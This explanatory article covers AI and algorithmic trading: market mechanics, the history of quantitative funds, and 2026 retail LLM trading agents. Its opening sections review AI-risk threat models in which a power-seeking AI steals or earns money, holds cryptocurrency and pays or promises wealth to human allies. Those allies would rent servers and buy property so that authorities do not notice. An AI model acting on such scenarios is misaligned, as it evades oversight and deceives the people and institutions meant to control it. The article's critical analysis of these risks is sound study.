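# AI trading, financial manipulation and offers of wealth: what machines have earned in markets and how financial systems withstand automated attack

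## Why would an AI offer anyone wealth, and how does trading make money?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides or executes the orders. Investment firms have used such programs for decades, and people have recently begun to let large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) trade too. Writers on the risks of advanced AI connect this to an older worry, that a system far more capable than today's might make or steal a great deal of money and offer some of it to people in return for help, such as renting computers on its behalf. They assume that a clever enough program could take large sums from markets and banks, and that some people would accept its offer.

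### The idea as its authors state it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom says would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking would let the AI steal money, and economic productivity would let it earn money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. To qualify, a trading program would have to outperform all investment firms combined, not just any single firm.

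The physicist Max Tegmark used the idea in a story, which the magazine Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secretive group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI named Prometheus that excels at programming other AI systems. The team wants money without asking the company's finance chief, and starts with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that pays people for small tasks such as transcribing audio. Programs written by Prometheus do the tasks under invented names. Each dollar spent on rented computers brings in more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. The doubling stops at about $1 million a day, because tasks run short and larger earnings would draw attention.

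The Omegas then consider the stock market but decide against it, mainly because they expect to earn far more by selling their own products, even if they beat other investors. New regulations on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) have also limited their options after a crash the year before. Tegmark notes that an ordinary investor might be pleased with a return of 9% a year, while Mechanical Turk had returned 9% an hour. Computer games look better, but they run on customers' machines, which Prometheus might use to escape. The team settles on animated films and series, which bring in over $100 million a day after three months.

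The figures are invented, so they are not evidence. Still, it is odd that the characters in a story so often told about an AI getting rich consider trading the worse business. Prometheus also offers nobody anything, since the Omegas own the money and do the hiring.

Holden Karnofsky describes something closer to an actual offer in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky restates Bostrom's list, which includes vast wealth "under the control of itself or any human allies", and then argues that the danger does not depend on superhuman ability. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Some copies might have the skills of quantitative traders, who trade using mathematical models. The AIs could tell human allies how to make lots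 of money and ask them in return to rent servers and buy property. Because humans would officially own the property, the authorities would find it hard to notice what was going on.

Karnofsky admits that it is hard to say how quickly such a population could make money in markets. The step from headcount to trading income looks like the weak step in his argument, because a hundred million traders with the same idea would all try to buy the same underpriced share, while that many programmers could each write a different program.

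Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists stealing, investing, selling goods and services, and gaining influence over wealthy people as ways for a misaligned system (one that seeks power its designers did not intend) to get money. How much money a system could control would depend on its starting position, abilities and competition. The paper separately lists ways to get human labour, which include paying people, sometimes for illegal work, and promising them wealth, power, health or happiness. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives nearly the same list, adds high-speed trading, and notes that the promises of future wealth could be true or false. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, lists payment alongside blackmail, trickery and simply asking. Because asking costs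 less than paying, an AI that wanted help would not necessarily need a fortune.

### Four conditions

An AI's offer of wealth is worth something only if the AI can obtain money, keep it, hand it over, and be believed. It can fail at any one of these even if it can do the other three.

To get money, an AI system has to earn it or steal it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points to North Korea, which has stolen billions through computer intrusions and cryptocurrency thefts, as a model that an uncontrolled AI might copy and improve on. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that an agent earning its own money must expect enough revenue to cover at least the cost of running the model, plus outside tools, rented computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Their examples of revenue are modest. One agent wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200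 in a week. The agents they cite completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, though that score dates from 2025 and stronger models have appeared since.

Cryptocurrency has made the technical part of keeping money easier. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the funds, and no bank has to check the holder's identity, so a program can hold money directly. Cryptocurrency is also easy to swap for goods and services, so *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) treats the ability to acquire it as nearly equivalent to the ability to acquire resources, which safety researchers commonly count as a dangerous capability. Some of their tests check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. But Qu and colleagues note that an agent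 with plenty of money still stops when the company hosting it switches off the machine. Carlsmith gives a simpler case, in which a laboratory notices that its system tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down.

Very large gains would also create a political problem. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined an AI that made trillions of dollars trading shares, and another replied that the world would close its stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance. That may be an overstatement, since courts and regulators have milder tools, such as freezing an account, that would often be enough.

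To give someone money, an AI has to deliver it in a form that the person can spend and that no bank or court will take back. Karnofsky's scenario avoids much of this difficulty, because the ally receives instructions instead of cash and earns the money in his or her own name. But the instructions have to work, so the difficulty moves back to obtaining the money.

The remaining condition is that people believe the offer. Someone who helps an AI now for payment later is extending credit to a party that no court can compel to pay, and it is hard to say whether any AI could make such a promise credible. Swindlers need to meet only this condition. They can advertise a miraculous trading program without having any profits, or even a program, as long as customers trust the advertisement.

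### Orders, prices and the spread

On most exchanges, trading runs through an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. An offer to buy is a bid, and an offer to sell is an ask. Here is a small, invented book for one company's shares:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $3.02 | | 800 |
| $3.00 | | 500 |
| $2.98 | 600 | |
| $2.96 | 900 | |

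The best ask is $3.00 and the best bid is $2.98. The two-cent gap between them is the spread. All the orders in the table are limit orders, which set the worst price the trader will accept and may never be filled. A trader in a hurry sends a market order instead, which trades immediately at the best prices available. A market order normally ensures a trade but does not guarantee the price, as the trading firm Optiver explains in *Orders and the order book*.

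Larger orders make this worse. *Understanding Order Types*, by staff of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of an investor who orders 1,000 shares at $3.00, gets 500 at that price and pays more for the rest. In the book above, the second 500 would cost $3.02 each, for a total of $3,010. If the investor then sold everything before any new orders arrived, he would get $2.98 for 600 shares and $2.96 for 400, or $2,972 in all. He would lose $38 even though nothing had happened to the company. The spread accounts for $20 of that, and the other $18 is market impact, the price movement that a trader's own orders cause. Someone trading ten million shares has to plan around market impact, which someone trading ten would hardly notice.

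### Where trading profits come from

The easiest trading profit to explain is the return for bearing market risk. Shares can fall sharply, so most investors will hold them only if they expect a better return than a safe deposit pays. Anyone can earn this higher return on average over long periods by buying and holding a broad basket of shares. This takes no skill, but investors will sometimes lose badly.

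Market makers earn money by supplying liquidity, which means standing ready to trade when others want to. In *Bid-Ask spread*, Optiver, itself a market maker, describes such firms as generally under contract to quote buying and selling prices continuously. A market maker that buys at $2.98 and sells at $3.00 earns two cents a share. It risks losing money to customers who know more than it does. If a company is about to announce bad news, the people selling at $2.98 are those who have already heard, and the market maker is left with shares worth less than it paid.

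Arbitrage exploits two prices for the same thing. If a share trades at $10.00 in one place and $10.03 in another, a trader can buy in the cheap market, sell in the dear one and keep three cents before costs. The buying pushes the low price up and the selling pushes the high price down, so the opportunity shrinks as traders use it. (Tegmark's Omegas found their arbitrage between two divisions of Amazon.)

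A trader with a better forecast makes money by buying when they expect a price to rise and being right more often than the price implied. Knowing that a company is good is not enough, because its share price may already reflect that. Traders can also profit by reacting faster than others. When good news makes a share worth $3.10, existing offers to sell at $3.00 remain in the order book for a moment, and the first program to react buys at that price. High-frequency trading depends on winning such races by milliseconds or less.

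### Splitting a 15% return into beta and alpha

A trader's profit alone says little about skill, since in a good year nearly everyone makes money. Investors therefore separate the part that came from the market. Beta is how strongly a portfolio moves with the market as a whole: a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 tends to gain 12% when the market gains 10%, and to lose 12% when it loses 10%. Alpha is return beyond what the portfolio's exposure to the market and to known styles explains. (A style is a familiar recipe, such as buying cheap shares or recent winners.) Leaving styles aside, the sum is:

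alpha = portfolio return − risk-free rate − beta × (market return − risk-free rate)

An AI-run fund of $100 million with a beta of 1.2 might return 15% a year before trading costs. If safe government debt pays 3% and the market returns 11%, the market earns 8% for its risk. The fund's beta implies 1.2 times that, or 9.6%. Adding the 3% available without risk gives 12.6%, so the remaining 2.4% of the fund's return is alpha.

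An investor could have earned the 12.6% without a fund manager by using leverage, which means trading with borrowed money. With $100 of savings and $20 borrowed at 3%, he puts $120 into the market, gains $13.20, pays 60 cents of interest and keeps $12.60. Leverage also multiplies losses, so an investor who borrows as much as he owns loses everything if the market halves.

Suppose the fund replaces all its holdings five times a year, and each replacement costs 0.4% of the portfolio in spreads and market impact. These trading costs reduce the return by 2 percentage points, to 13%, and the alpha to 0.4%. On $100 million, that alpha is $400,000 before staff and computing costs.

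The Sharpe ratio accounts for risk by dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of that return, meaning how widely it swings from year to year. If the fund's volatility is 20%, its ratio is 0.6 before costs (12 divided by 20) and 0.5 after costs. A market with a volatility of 16% would also have a ratio of 0.5 (8 divided by 16), so by this measure the fund's clients would have done no better than people who held the whole market.

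Even the alpha before costs would be hard to tell from luck. With these numbers, the part of the fund's swings that the market does not explain is about 5.6 percentage points a year. An average alpha of 2.4% would need about 22 years of results to pass the usual statistical test (two standard errors from zero), so a good month or even a good year is very little evidence that a trading program has skill.

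Developers avoid the wait by running a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have done on past data. Backtests are so easy to run that developers can test many strategies, and some worthless ones will pass by chance. If a worthless strategy has a one in 20 chance of passing, about 50 out of 1,000 will appear to work.

### The efficient-market hypothesis

The efficient-market hypothesis gives economists a general reason to expect alpha to be scarce. It holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to earn more than a fair reward for risk. Eugene Fama's 1970 review of the evidence made three versions of the hypothesis standard, which differ in what information they count as available.

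Under the weak form of the efficient-market hypothesis, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so a program that studies charts will find no alpha. The semi-strong form extends this to all public information, including company accounts and news reports. In the strong form, prices reflect private information too, so even a director who knows of a secret merger could not profit from it. Few economists defend the strong form literally. The other two have held up better as approximations, though researchers have reported many exceptions. These exceptions are still disputed, because a strategy that appears to earn alpha may only be earning the reward for a risk that the calculation left out.

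Perfect efficiency also has a logical problem, which Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. Gathering information costs money. If prices already reflected all of it, traders couldn't recover that cost, so they would stop gathering information and prices would no longer reflect it. Some profit must therefore remain to pay the best-informed traders for their research.

For an AI, the semi-strong form matters most, because language models read public text. The hypothesis describes prices that today's traders set with today's methods, so it does not rule out that a better reader could find something they had all missed. That reader would still have to buy from the order book, and its purchases would push the price towards the level its information justified. How much it could earn before the price adjusted would depend on the size of the mistake and the depth of the market, as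 well as on its intelligence.

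## How did computers and early AI come to trade on stock markets?

Computers transmitted stock orders for years before they were used to decide what to buy or sell. In the early 1970s, people on the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still filled orders to buy shares. A member called a specialist kept the order book for each share and matched buyers with sellers. In 1976 the exchange started its Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which sent small orders to the specialist electronically. An upgrade in 1984, SuperDOT, took orders of up to 2,000 shares, and 15 years later it handled 90% of the exchange's volume, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

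A specialist still completed each trade on the NYSE, and the members who owned the exchange wanted to keep it that way. When the NYSE joined an electronic link between exchanges in 1978, orders from other cities came out of a teletype machine and went to a specialist on paper. Bill Lupien, who had suggested linking the exchanges, later said that they could have automated the trades too, but the NYSE didn't want to. Rival markets did automate trades. The Toronto Stock Exchange's computers began matching buyers and sellers in 1977, at first in 90 stocks. NASDAQ, a market of dealers linked by screens, began executing trades electronically in 1984, according to the SEC Historical Society.

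An order-routing system can hardly be called AI, because it neither learns rules from data nor draws conclusions from a store of expert knowledge.

Program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a whole basket of shares at once, came a little closer to making decisions. *NYSE Votes to Tighten Program Trading Rules* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) explains its best-known form, index arbitrage. A stock index future is a contract whose value follows an index of shares. If the future costs $252 and the shares themselves cost $250, the program sells the future, buys the shares and keeps the difference, less interest and trading costs, when the two prices meet. The decision took only a subtraction, and the computer was useful because it could send hundreds of orders before the gap closed. Many experts thought program trading played a key role in the crash of October 1987, and the New York Stock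 Exchange then barred index arbitrage from its SuperDOT order system on days when the Dow Jones average moved more than 50 points. Program trading survived, and in 2006 it made up about 30% of the exchange's volume by the exchange's own count, which included any basket of 15 or more stocks.

### Statistical arbitrage and pairs trading

The price of an index future must match the index when the contract expires. Statistical arbitrage relies on weaker relationships between prices, which have usually held in the past and may hold again. Gerry Bamberger, a researcher at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, devised a strategy of this kind in 1982 or 1983, and by 1985 it was earning the bank significant profits, as the mathematician and fund manager Edward Thorp recounts in *Statistical Arbitrage Part II*. Bamberger's boss, Nunzio Tartaglia, expanded it with a team of physicists, mathematicians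 and computer scientists.

The simplest version is pairs trading. Suppose shares in two soft-drink companies, A and B, have both traded near $50 for a year, and the gap between their prices has a standard deviation of $1. If A rises to $52 while B stays at $50, the gap is two standard deviations wide. The program then borrows 100 shares of A and sells them for $5,200, to buy them back later, which is called short selling. It also buys 104 shares of B for $5,200.

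If both prices then settle at $51, the program gains $100 on A and $104 on B. If the whole market slumps and both fall to $45, it gains $700 on A and loses $520 on B, so it still makes $180. The strategy is attractive because its profit hardly depends on the direction of the market. Trading costs come to about $20, at five cents a share for each purchase or sale.

The computer trades without information about why the gap opened. In the lecture notes *Pairs Trading*, Skiena suggests that one large investor may have bought or sold a single company's shares, in which case the gap should close once that investor has finished. But A may have risen because its business has improved. If A goes on to $60 and B stays where it is, the trade loses $800, about four times what it would have made if the gap had closed.

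Economists later tested a rule of this kind on US share prices from 1962 to 1997. Their program matched pairs of shares over twelve months, traded them for the next six, and opened a position whenever the gap between a pair's prices passed two standard deviations. The rule made money, but waiting a day before each trade cut the return by roughly a third. Some of the apparent profit had come from the bid-ask spread, because the recorded price is more likely to be the ask after a share has risen and the bid after it has fallen.

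Bamberger's own system traded groups of two to thirteen companies in the same industry, buying and selling short equal amounts in each group. Its excess returns came mainly from recent price moves that reversed within a short time. *Statistical Arbitrage*, the next instalment of Thorp's account, describes how he and Bamberger went into partnership after Bamberger left the bank. They tested the system in an 1,100-square-foot computer room with gigabyte disk drives the size of washing machines.

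Thorp then replaced the industry groups with factor analysis. This statistical method splits each share's daily return into parts due to shared influences, such as the market, interest rates or the oil price, and a remainder specific to the company. The program chose purchases and short sales so that the shared parts roughly cancelled, and its monthly returns had almost no correlation with the market's. Thorp's *Statistical Arbitrage Part I* describes another stage of the work, in which computers continually calculated a "fair" price for each of about 1,000 heavily traded companies.

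Morgan Stanley's version did not last. Thorp writes that it reportedly grew to about $900 million of purchases and an equal amount of short sales in 1988, and that the bank was rumoured to have lost money. He suspects that the original effect had weakened and that such large trades moved prices enough to take much of the remaining profit. Tartaglia left the bank in 1989, according to WatersTechnology's *TST Interviews Nunzio Tartaglia*.

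David Shaw, a former computer science professor at Columbia University, was among those who had already left. He spent a day with Thorp in the spring of 1988, looking for $10 million to start a firm. Thorp was impressed but declined because he already had a statistical arbitrage system. Shaw found other backers, and D. E. Shaw began with statistical arbitrage and used it to pay for a wider research business staffed largely from universities.

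These programs are better described as applied statistics than as AI, though the choice of label is partly a matter of taste. People chose the rule, and the computer estimated the numbers that went into it.

### Renaissance Technologies and hidden Markov models

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons, has a stronger claim, because it hired people who had taught computers to recognise speech. Peter Brown joined in 1993 after nine years at IBM applying machine learning to speech and translation, according to the Simons Foundation's *Peter Brown*. He had been the first graduate student of Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for work on neural networks. Markets Media's *Renaissance Technologies CEO Says Investing Is Giant Problem in Math* reports that Brown, who left IBM with his colleague Robert Mercer, says he did so for purely financial reasons,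 because his daughter had just been born and Simons offered to double his salary. Lalit Bahl, who had managed IBM's speech algorithms group, followed in 1998.

Their best-documented joint work is a speech recogniser. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) describes a program that recognised separately spoken words from a 20,000-word vocabulary after training on about 20 minutes of a new user's speech. The paper attributes much of the program's accuracy to hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence of measurements as the output of a process that moves between states nobody can observe directly. In speech, the measurements describe the sound wave and the states are parts of words. The program calculates which states probably produced the sound, based on how likely each state is to produce a given measurement and how likely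 one state is to follow another.

When the model is applied to prices, the measurements are daily returns and the hidden states are market conditions. Suppose a model has two states. In the calm state, the average daily return is 0.1% and the volatility is 0.8%; in the turbulent state, the average is −0.2% and the volatility is 2%. A calm day has a 5% chance of being followed by a turbulent one, and a turbulent day has a 10% chance of being followed by a calm one.

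For example, the program might start the day with a 90% probability that the market is calm, which gives a forecast return of 0.07%. The market then falls 2%. A return close to −2% is about eight times as likely in the turbulent state as in the calm one, so the probability of turbulence rises from 10% to 48%. Allowing for a possible change of state overnight lowers this to 46% for the next day, and the forecast return becomes about −0.04%. An average of past returns would have reacted more slowly, because a single day has little effect on it.

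The Baum–Welch algorithm, named partly after Leonard Baum, works without anyone labelling the past days as calm or turbulent. It finds the averages and probabilities by repeatedly adjusting them to make the observed history more likely. Baum worked with Simons at the company that preceded Renaissance and left in 1984 amid steep losses. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Baum had come to trade largely on his own judgement, so the losses are poor evidence about the method.

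The example may make the hidden Markov model sound more useful than it is. A related model built in the late 1990s was tested on daily values of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It was no better than simpler models at forecasting the average return, though it was better at forecasting the range of likely returns. Renaissance keeps its models secret, so it is unclear how much of its trading ever relied on hidden Markov models. Its hires do show that it wanted people used to finding weak signals in long, noisy records. A program that learns its states from data in this way is a form of machine learning, so it can fairly be called AI.

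### Expert systems, neural networks and genetic algorithms

Other firms adopted what was then called AI, starting with expert systems. To build one, programmers interviewed experienced people and turned what they said into if-then rules, which the computer applied to new cases. Manufacturers Hanover Trust, a New York bank, developed an expert system called TARA in the late 1980s to advise its currency traders, who still made the final decisions.

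A neural network learns its own rule from past examples. It combines inputs, such as a company's earnings and recent returns, through layers of weighted sums, and a training program adjusts the weights until the output fits the examples. In 1988 the economist Halbert White trained a network on the daily returns of IBM shares. It fitted the days it was trained on but was close to useless on others. Fund managers still used neural networks. Bradford Lewis picked shares with them for Fidelity's Disciplined Equity Fund, which did well in the early 1990s but lagged the S&P 500 later in the decade.

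Genetic algorithms imitate breeding. The program starts with many random trading rules, scores each on past prices, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. LBS Capital Management in Florida used genetic algorithms, neural networks and expert systems together to manage $600 million, according to a 1996 survey of data mining by Usama Fayyad and colleagues. First Quadrant, a Californian investment manager, also used genetic algorithms to develop forecasting rules. David Leinweber, one of its managing directors, became better known for warning against the practice. He searched a large collection of international statistics for the best match to the S&P 500 and found that butter production in Bangladesh accounted for 75% of the index's variation. Adding a few more series, including sheep populations, raised the figure to 99%.

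Leinweber's joke applies especially to genetic algorithms, which run thousands of backtests by design. In 1999, Franklin Allen and Risto Karjalainen tested them more fairly by evolving trading rules on part of the S&P 500's history since 1928 and trying them on later years. After trading costs, the rules did not consistently beat buying and holding the index.

The Prediction Company lasted 27 years, the longest of the named examples. The physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard founded it in Santa Fe in 1991 with Jim McGill to apply their knowledge of chaotic systems and machine learning to markets. The Swiss bank UBS later owned the firm and sold it in 2013 to the hedge fund Millennium, which closed it in 2018. Its long run suggests that it was not a failure, though it never came to dominate the markets.

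### Pennies, linked exchanges and high-frequency trading

Changes in market rules did more than any of these methods to automate everyday trading. Until 1997 US exchanges generally quoted shares in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could hardly be less than 12.5 cents. They moved to sixteenths that year and to cents by April 2001. On 1,000 shares, the smallest possible spread fell from $125 to $10. A person handling a few hundred trades a day would struggle to live on that, but a program can still make good money by handling hundreds of thousands. Smaller price steps also made it cheap to offer the best price, since a trader had to beat the next bid by only one cent.

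The SEC then adopted Regulation National Market System in 2005 and phased it in over the next two years. Its order protection rule stops a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than another venue displays, provided a computer can trade against the better price immediately. Prices that a specialist had to confirm by hand got no protection, so the NYSE finally automated most of its trading.

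The rule made it easier for new exchanges to compete, because brokers had to send them orders whenever they showed the best price. One company's shares now traded in many order books at once, so when the price changed in one, the fastest programs could take outdated offers in the others. According to the SEC's 2010 *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009, and the average time it took to fill a small order there fell from about 10 seconds to 0.7. Estimates of high-frequency trading typically put it at 50% or more of US share volume.

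Much of that trading needed little intelligence. A program that cancels its offers in New York when the price drops in Chicago can follow a very short rule, and it profits by acting before other traders. Speed alone does not make such a system AI, though some high-frequency firms did use machine learning to forecast prices over the next few seconds.

### Text, satellites and the return of machine learning

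In the 2010s funds began feeding their programs material that earlier ones could not use, starting with text. The economist Paul Tetlock had shown in 2007 that a computer could count the gloomy words in a daily Wall Street Journal column, and that unusually gloomy columns preceded small falls in share prices which later reversed. In a 2010 paper, Johan Bollen and colleagues reported that a measure of public mood on Twitter predicted the daily direction of the Dow Jones average almost 87% of the time in a test covering 15 trading days. A London firm, Derwent Capital, started a fund based on the idea in 2011 and closed it soon afterwards.

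Analysts then began to use pictures. By 2010 an analyst at UBS was estimating Walmart's sales before the retailer reported them by studying satellite photographs of its car parks, and specialist companies later trained image-recognition programs to count the cars. Such data gives traders an advantage when others do not have it, and that advantage tends to wear off. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that its customers would be able to buy satellite data for $10 a month.

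Neural networks also came back, with far more data and computing power. In a 2020 paper, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu compared how well machine-learning methods forecast the returns of nearly 30,000 US shares over 60 years. Neural networks and decision trees, which sort shares by a series of yes-or-no questions, did best, but the best network explained only about 0.4% of the variation in individual shares' monthly returns. Sentient Investment Management revived genetic methods, breeding trading programs on a large network of computers, but shut its fund in 2018 after less than two years.

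### Language-model agents at retail brokers in 2026

Until recently, customers of ordinary brokers usually had to write code to automate a trading strategy. In 2026 several brokers let them describe what they wanted in English to an LLM trading agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose what to buy and sell and then sends the orders. Many brokers connect agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a language model to use outside software. The broker publishes a set of functions, such as reading a balance, fetching a price or placing an order. The model calls one function and uses the result to choose the next, within any limits the customer and the broker have set.

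Moomoo, a trading platform owned by the Nasdaq-listed group Futu, opened its systems to customers' own agents in April, with simulated trading as the default (Moomoo, 2026). Its stricter Australian version required customers to authorise every order with a password. Robinhood allowed outside agents in May and announced its own, built into its app, on 29 September. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer named the agent, chose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and could then ask for anything from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a strategy that runs all night. The agent can access only the money in a separate account, and the customer has to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off.

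In October, Interactive Brokers went further by letting eligible clients authorise an AI to watch more than 75,000 shares, options and funds and trade them by the client's criteria, without approval of each order (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had launched its own agent service in June. In November it added spending caps and a switch that stops the agent after a chosen percentage loss, as PYMNTS reports in *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026).

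Some customers divide the work among several agents. Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, runs three Claude agents from his laptop, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. "Alex" looks for promising shares, "Sarah" checks the holdings before the market closes, and "Elena" writes a weekly report.

Larger institutions have been more cautious. Charles Schwab, with $13.3 trillion of client assets, blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as its customers, and JPMorgan Chase also restricts outside agents (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). Schwab plans a connection that would let an agent read balances but not move money. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly half of the professional firms had generative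 AI in production, though few seem ready to let it act alone. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because their work depends on relationships with other people.

It is hard to tell how much trading the new agents do. Robinhood (2026) says that over 150,000 customers have opened accounts for agents, and that these agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts calls these uses transactions, but a use can be a price check, so the number of trades is probably far smaller. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that automated trades made up 3.14% of its volume in the week ending 19 October 2026, a figure The Block's *Binance Intelligence* quotes in a discussion of AI agents. The count presumably excludes the market makers and funds that have long traded there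 by program.

Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, gave the boldest forecast, telling the Journal that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's volume by the end of the year. He was promoting the service, and his forecast covers only Moomoo's customers, not the market as a whole.

These agents are more clearly AI than any earlier trading system, since a language model can read a company's accounts and decide how to act on them. But a customer can also ask an agent to buy a share whenever its price drops 5%. Once the model has turned that request into a rule, the resulting trading is no more sophisticated than the program trading of the 1980s.

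## Have trading machines made money, and for whom?

The agents that retail brokers introduced in 2026 have traded for only a few months, but older trading machines have much longer records. A few have earned billions of dollars, mostly for the people who built and own them. Outside investors have done less well, sometimes even when they bought a fund from the same firm.

### Renaissance's Medallion fund

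Medallion, the main fund of Renaissance Technologies, has the best long record of any known fund. From 1988 to 2018 it returned an average of about 66% a year before fees and 39% after, with no losing year before fees. Renaissance does not publish the fund's results, so these figures come from Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market*.

The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested at Medallion's returns before fees would have grown to about $399 million by the end of 2018, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). Cornell also imagined an investor who knew at the start of every month whether shares would beat safe government debt, and always held the better of the two. That investor would have ended with $331,288, far less than Medallion, because perfect foresight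 is worth less when it can be used only once a month.

Medallion holds thousands of positions, mostly for short periods. Robert Mercer, one of the speech researchers whom Renaissance hired from IBM, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. The fund also uses a lot of leverage, which lenders supply cheaply because its returns are steady. This leverage makes the 66% return less surprising. A fund that holds $6 of shares for each $1 of its own needs to earn only 11% on the shares, before interest, to make 66% on its own money.

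A consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper saw Medallion as a technology business that needs little capital, and thought the paper should have compared it with high-speed trading firms instead. That seems right, though Cornell and the others Whyte interviewed could not name another quantitative fund that had done as well for as long.

The fund pays out its profits every year, so nobody turned $100 into $399 million. At 39% a year, $10 billion would have grown to more than $7 trillion in 20 years, but Renaissance has kept the fund at around $10 billion because Jim Simons believed the algorithms would stop working if it grew too large. Renaissance stopped taking new money from clients in 1993 and removed outsiders altogether in 2005, according to *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024). Medallion's fees rose to 5% of assets and 44% of profits, but since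 2005 only current and former staff have paid them, so the money stays within much the same group of people.

### The funds Renaissance sells to outsiders

Outsiders can invest in other Renaissance funds. The largest, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), opened in July 2005. By the end of 2020 it had returned 8.05% a year, against 9.6% for the S&P 500, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*. RIEF's clients were therefore getting nothing like Medallion's returns. The shortfall against the index does not show that RIEF's managers lacked skill, because a fund with a low beta can trail the index and still earn some alpha.

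The gap was widest in 2020. Medallion gained 76%, according to one of its investors. RIEF lost 19% and two newer funds for outsiders lost 32% and 31%, according to investor letters described in BNN Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results*. Simons added $2.6 billion to his fortune that year and ranked second on Bloomberg's list of the best-paid managers. *Simons Makes Billions While Renaissance Investors Fume at Losses* reports that he was the only manager in the top 15 whose clients lost money.

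Medallion's 76% gain and RIEF's 19% loss are about as close as finance comes to a controlled experiment on how the kind of forecast affects returns. The Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that the funds use the same software and have the same senior managers. But RIEF holds its shares for six months to a year, while Medallion trades much faster and borrows more. When the pandemic moved prices in ways unlike anything in the historical data, Medallion's programs could adjust within weeks, while RIEF still held positions that its models had chosen for earlier conditions.

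Clients responded by leaving, and the two newer funds, which held about $29 billion before 2020, had become one merged fund with $3.6 billion by 2024, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s 2024 Rebirth*. Results have since improved. In 2024 RIEF gained 22.7%, roughly matching the S&P 500's 23%, while Medallion gained 30%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Tech and Two Sigma lead 2024 quant gains*. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that RIEF gained 12.3% and the merged fund 22.4% in the first ten months of 2026.

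### Virtu's one losing day

High-frequency trading firms can make money even more consistently than Medallion. In March 2014 Virtu Financial, a market maker preparing to go public, disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days from 2009 through 2013. An amended version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) extended the count to 1,278 days, still with only one losing day.

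The same document says that 49.6% of Virtu's trades did not make a profit. It is possible to be wrong almost half the time and still win nearly every day because Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day. Suppose that each trade wins or loses the same small amount, that it has a 50.4% chance of winning, and that the trades do not affect one another. The chance of a losing day then depends on how many trades the firm makes:

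| Trades in a day | Chance of losing money that day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% |
| 1,000 | about 40% |
| 10,000 | about 21% |
| 100,000 | about 0.6% |
| 3.2 million | practically zero |

Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of trades, but the typical gain or loss from luck grows only with the square root of that number. With a hundred times as many trades, expected profit is a hundred times larger and the typical gain or loss from luck is only ten times larger.

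The results of real trades are correlated. If Virtu owned thousands of shares and the market fell, it would lose on most of them at once, however many trades it had made. The firm therefore tries to offset each purchase by selling the same thing or something nearly equivalent, which leaves it with little more than the spread. This protection is imperfect. If the trades were independent, almost every day's income would fall within 15% of the average, but Virtu's winning days ranged from about $500,000 to more than $5 million. On about four days in five it made between $1 million and $2 million.

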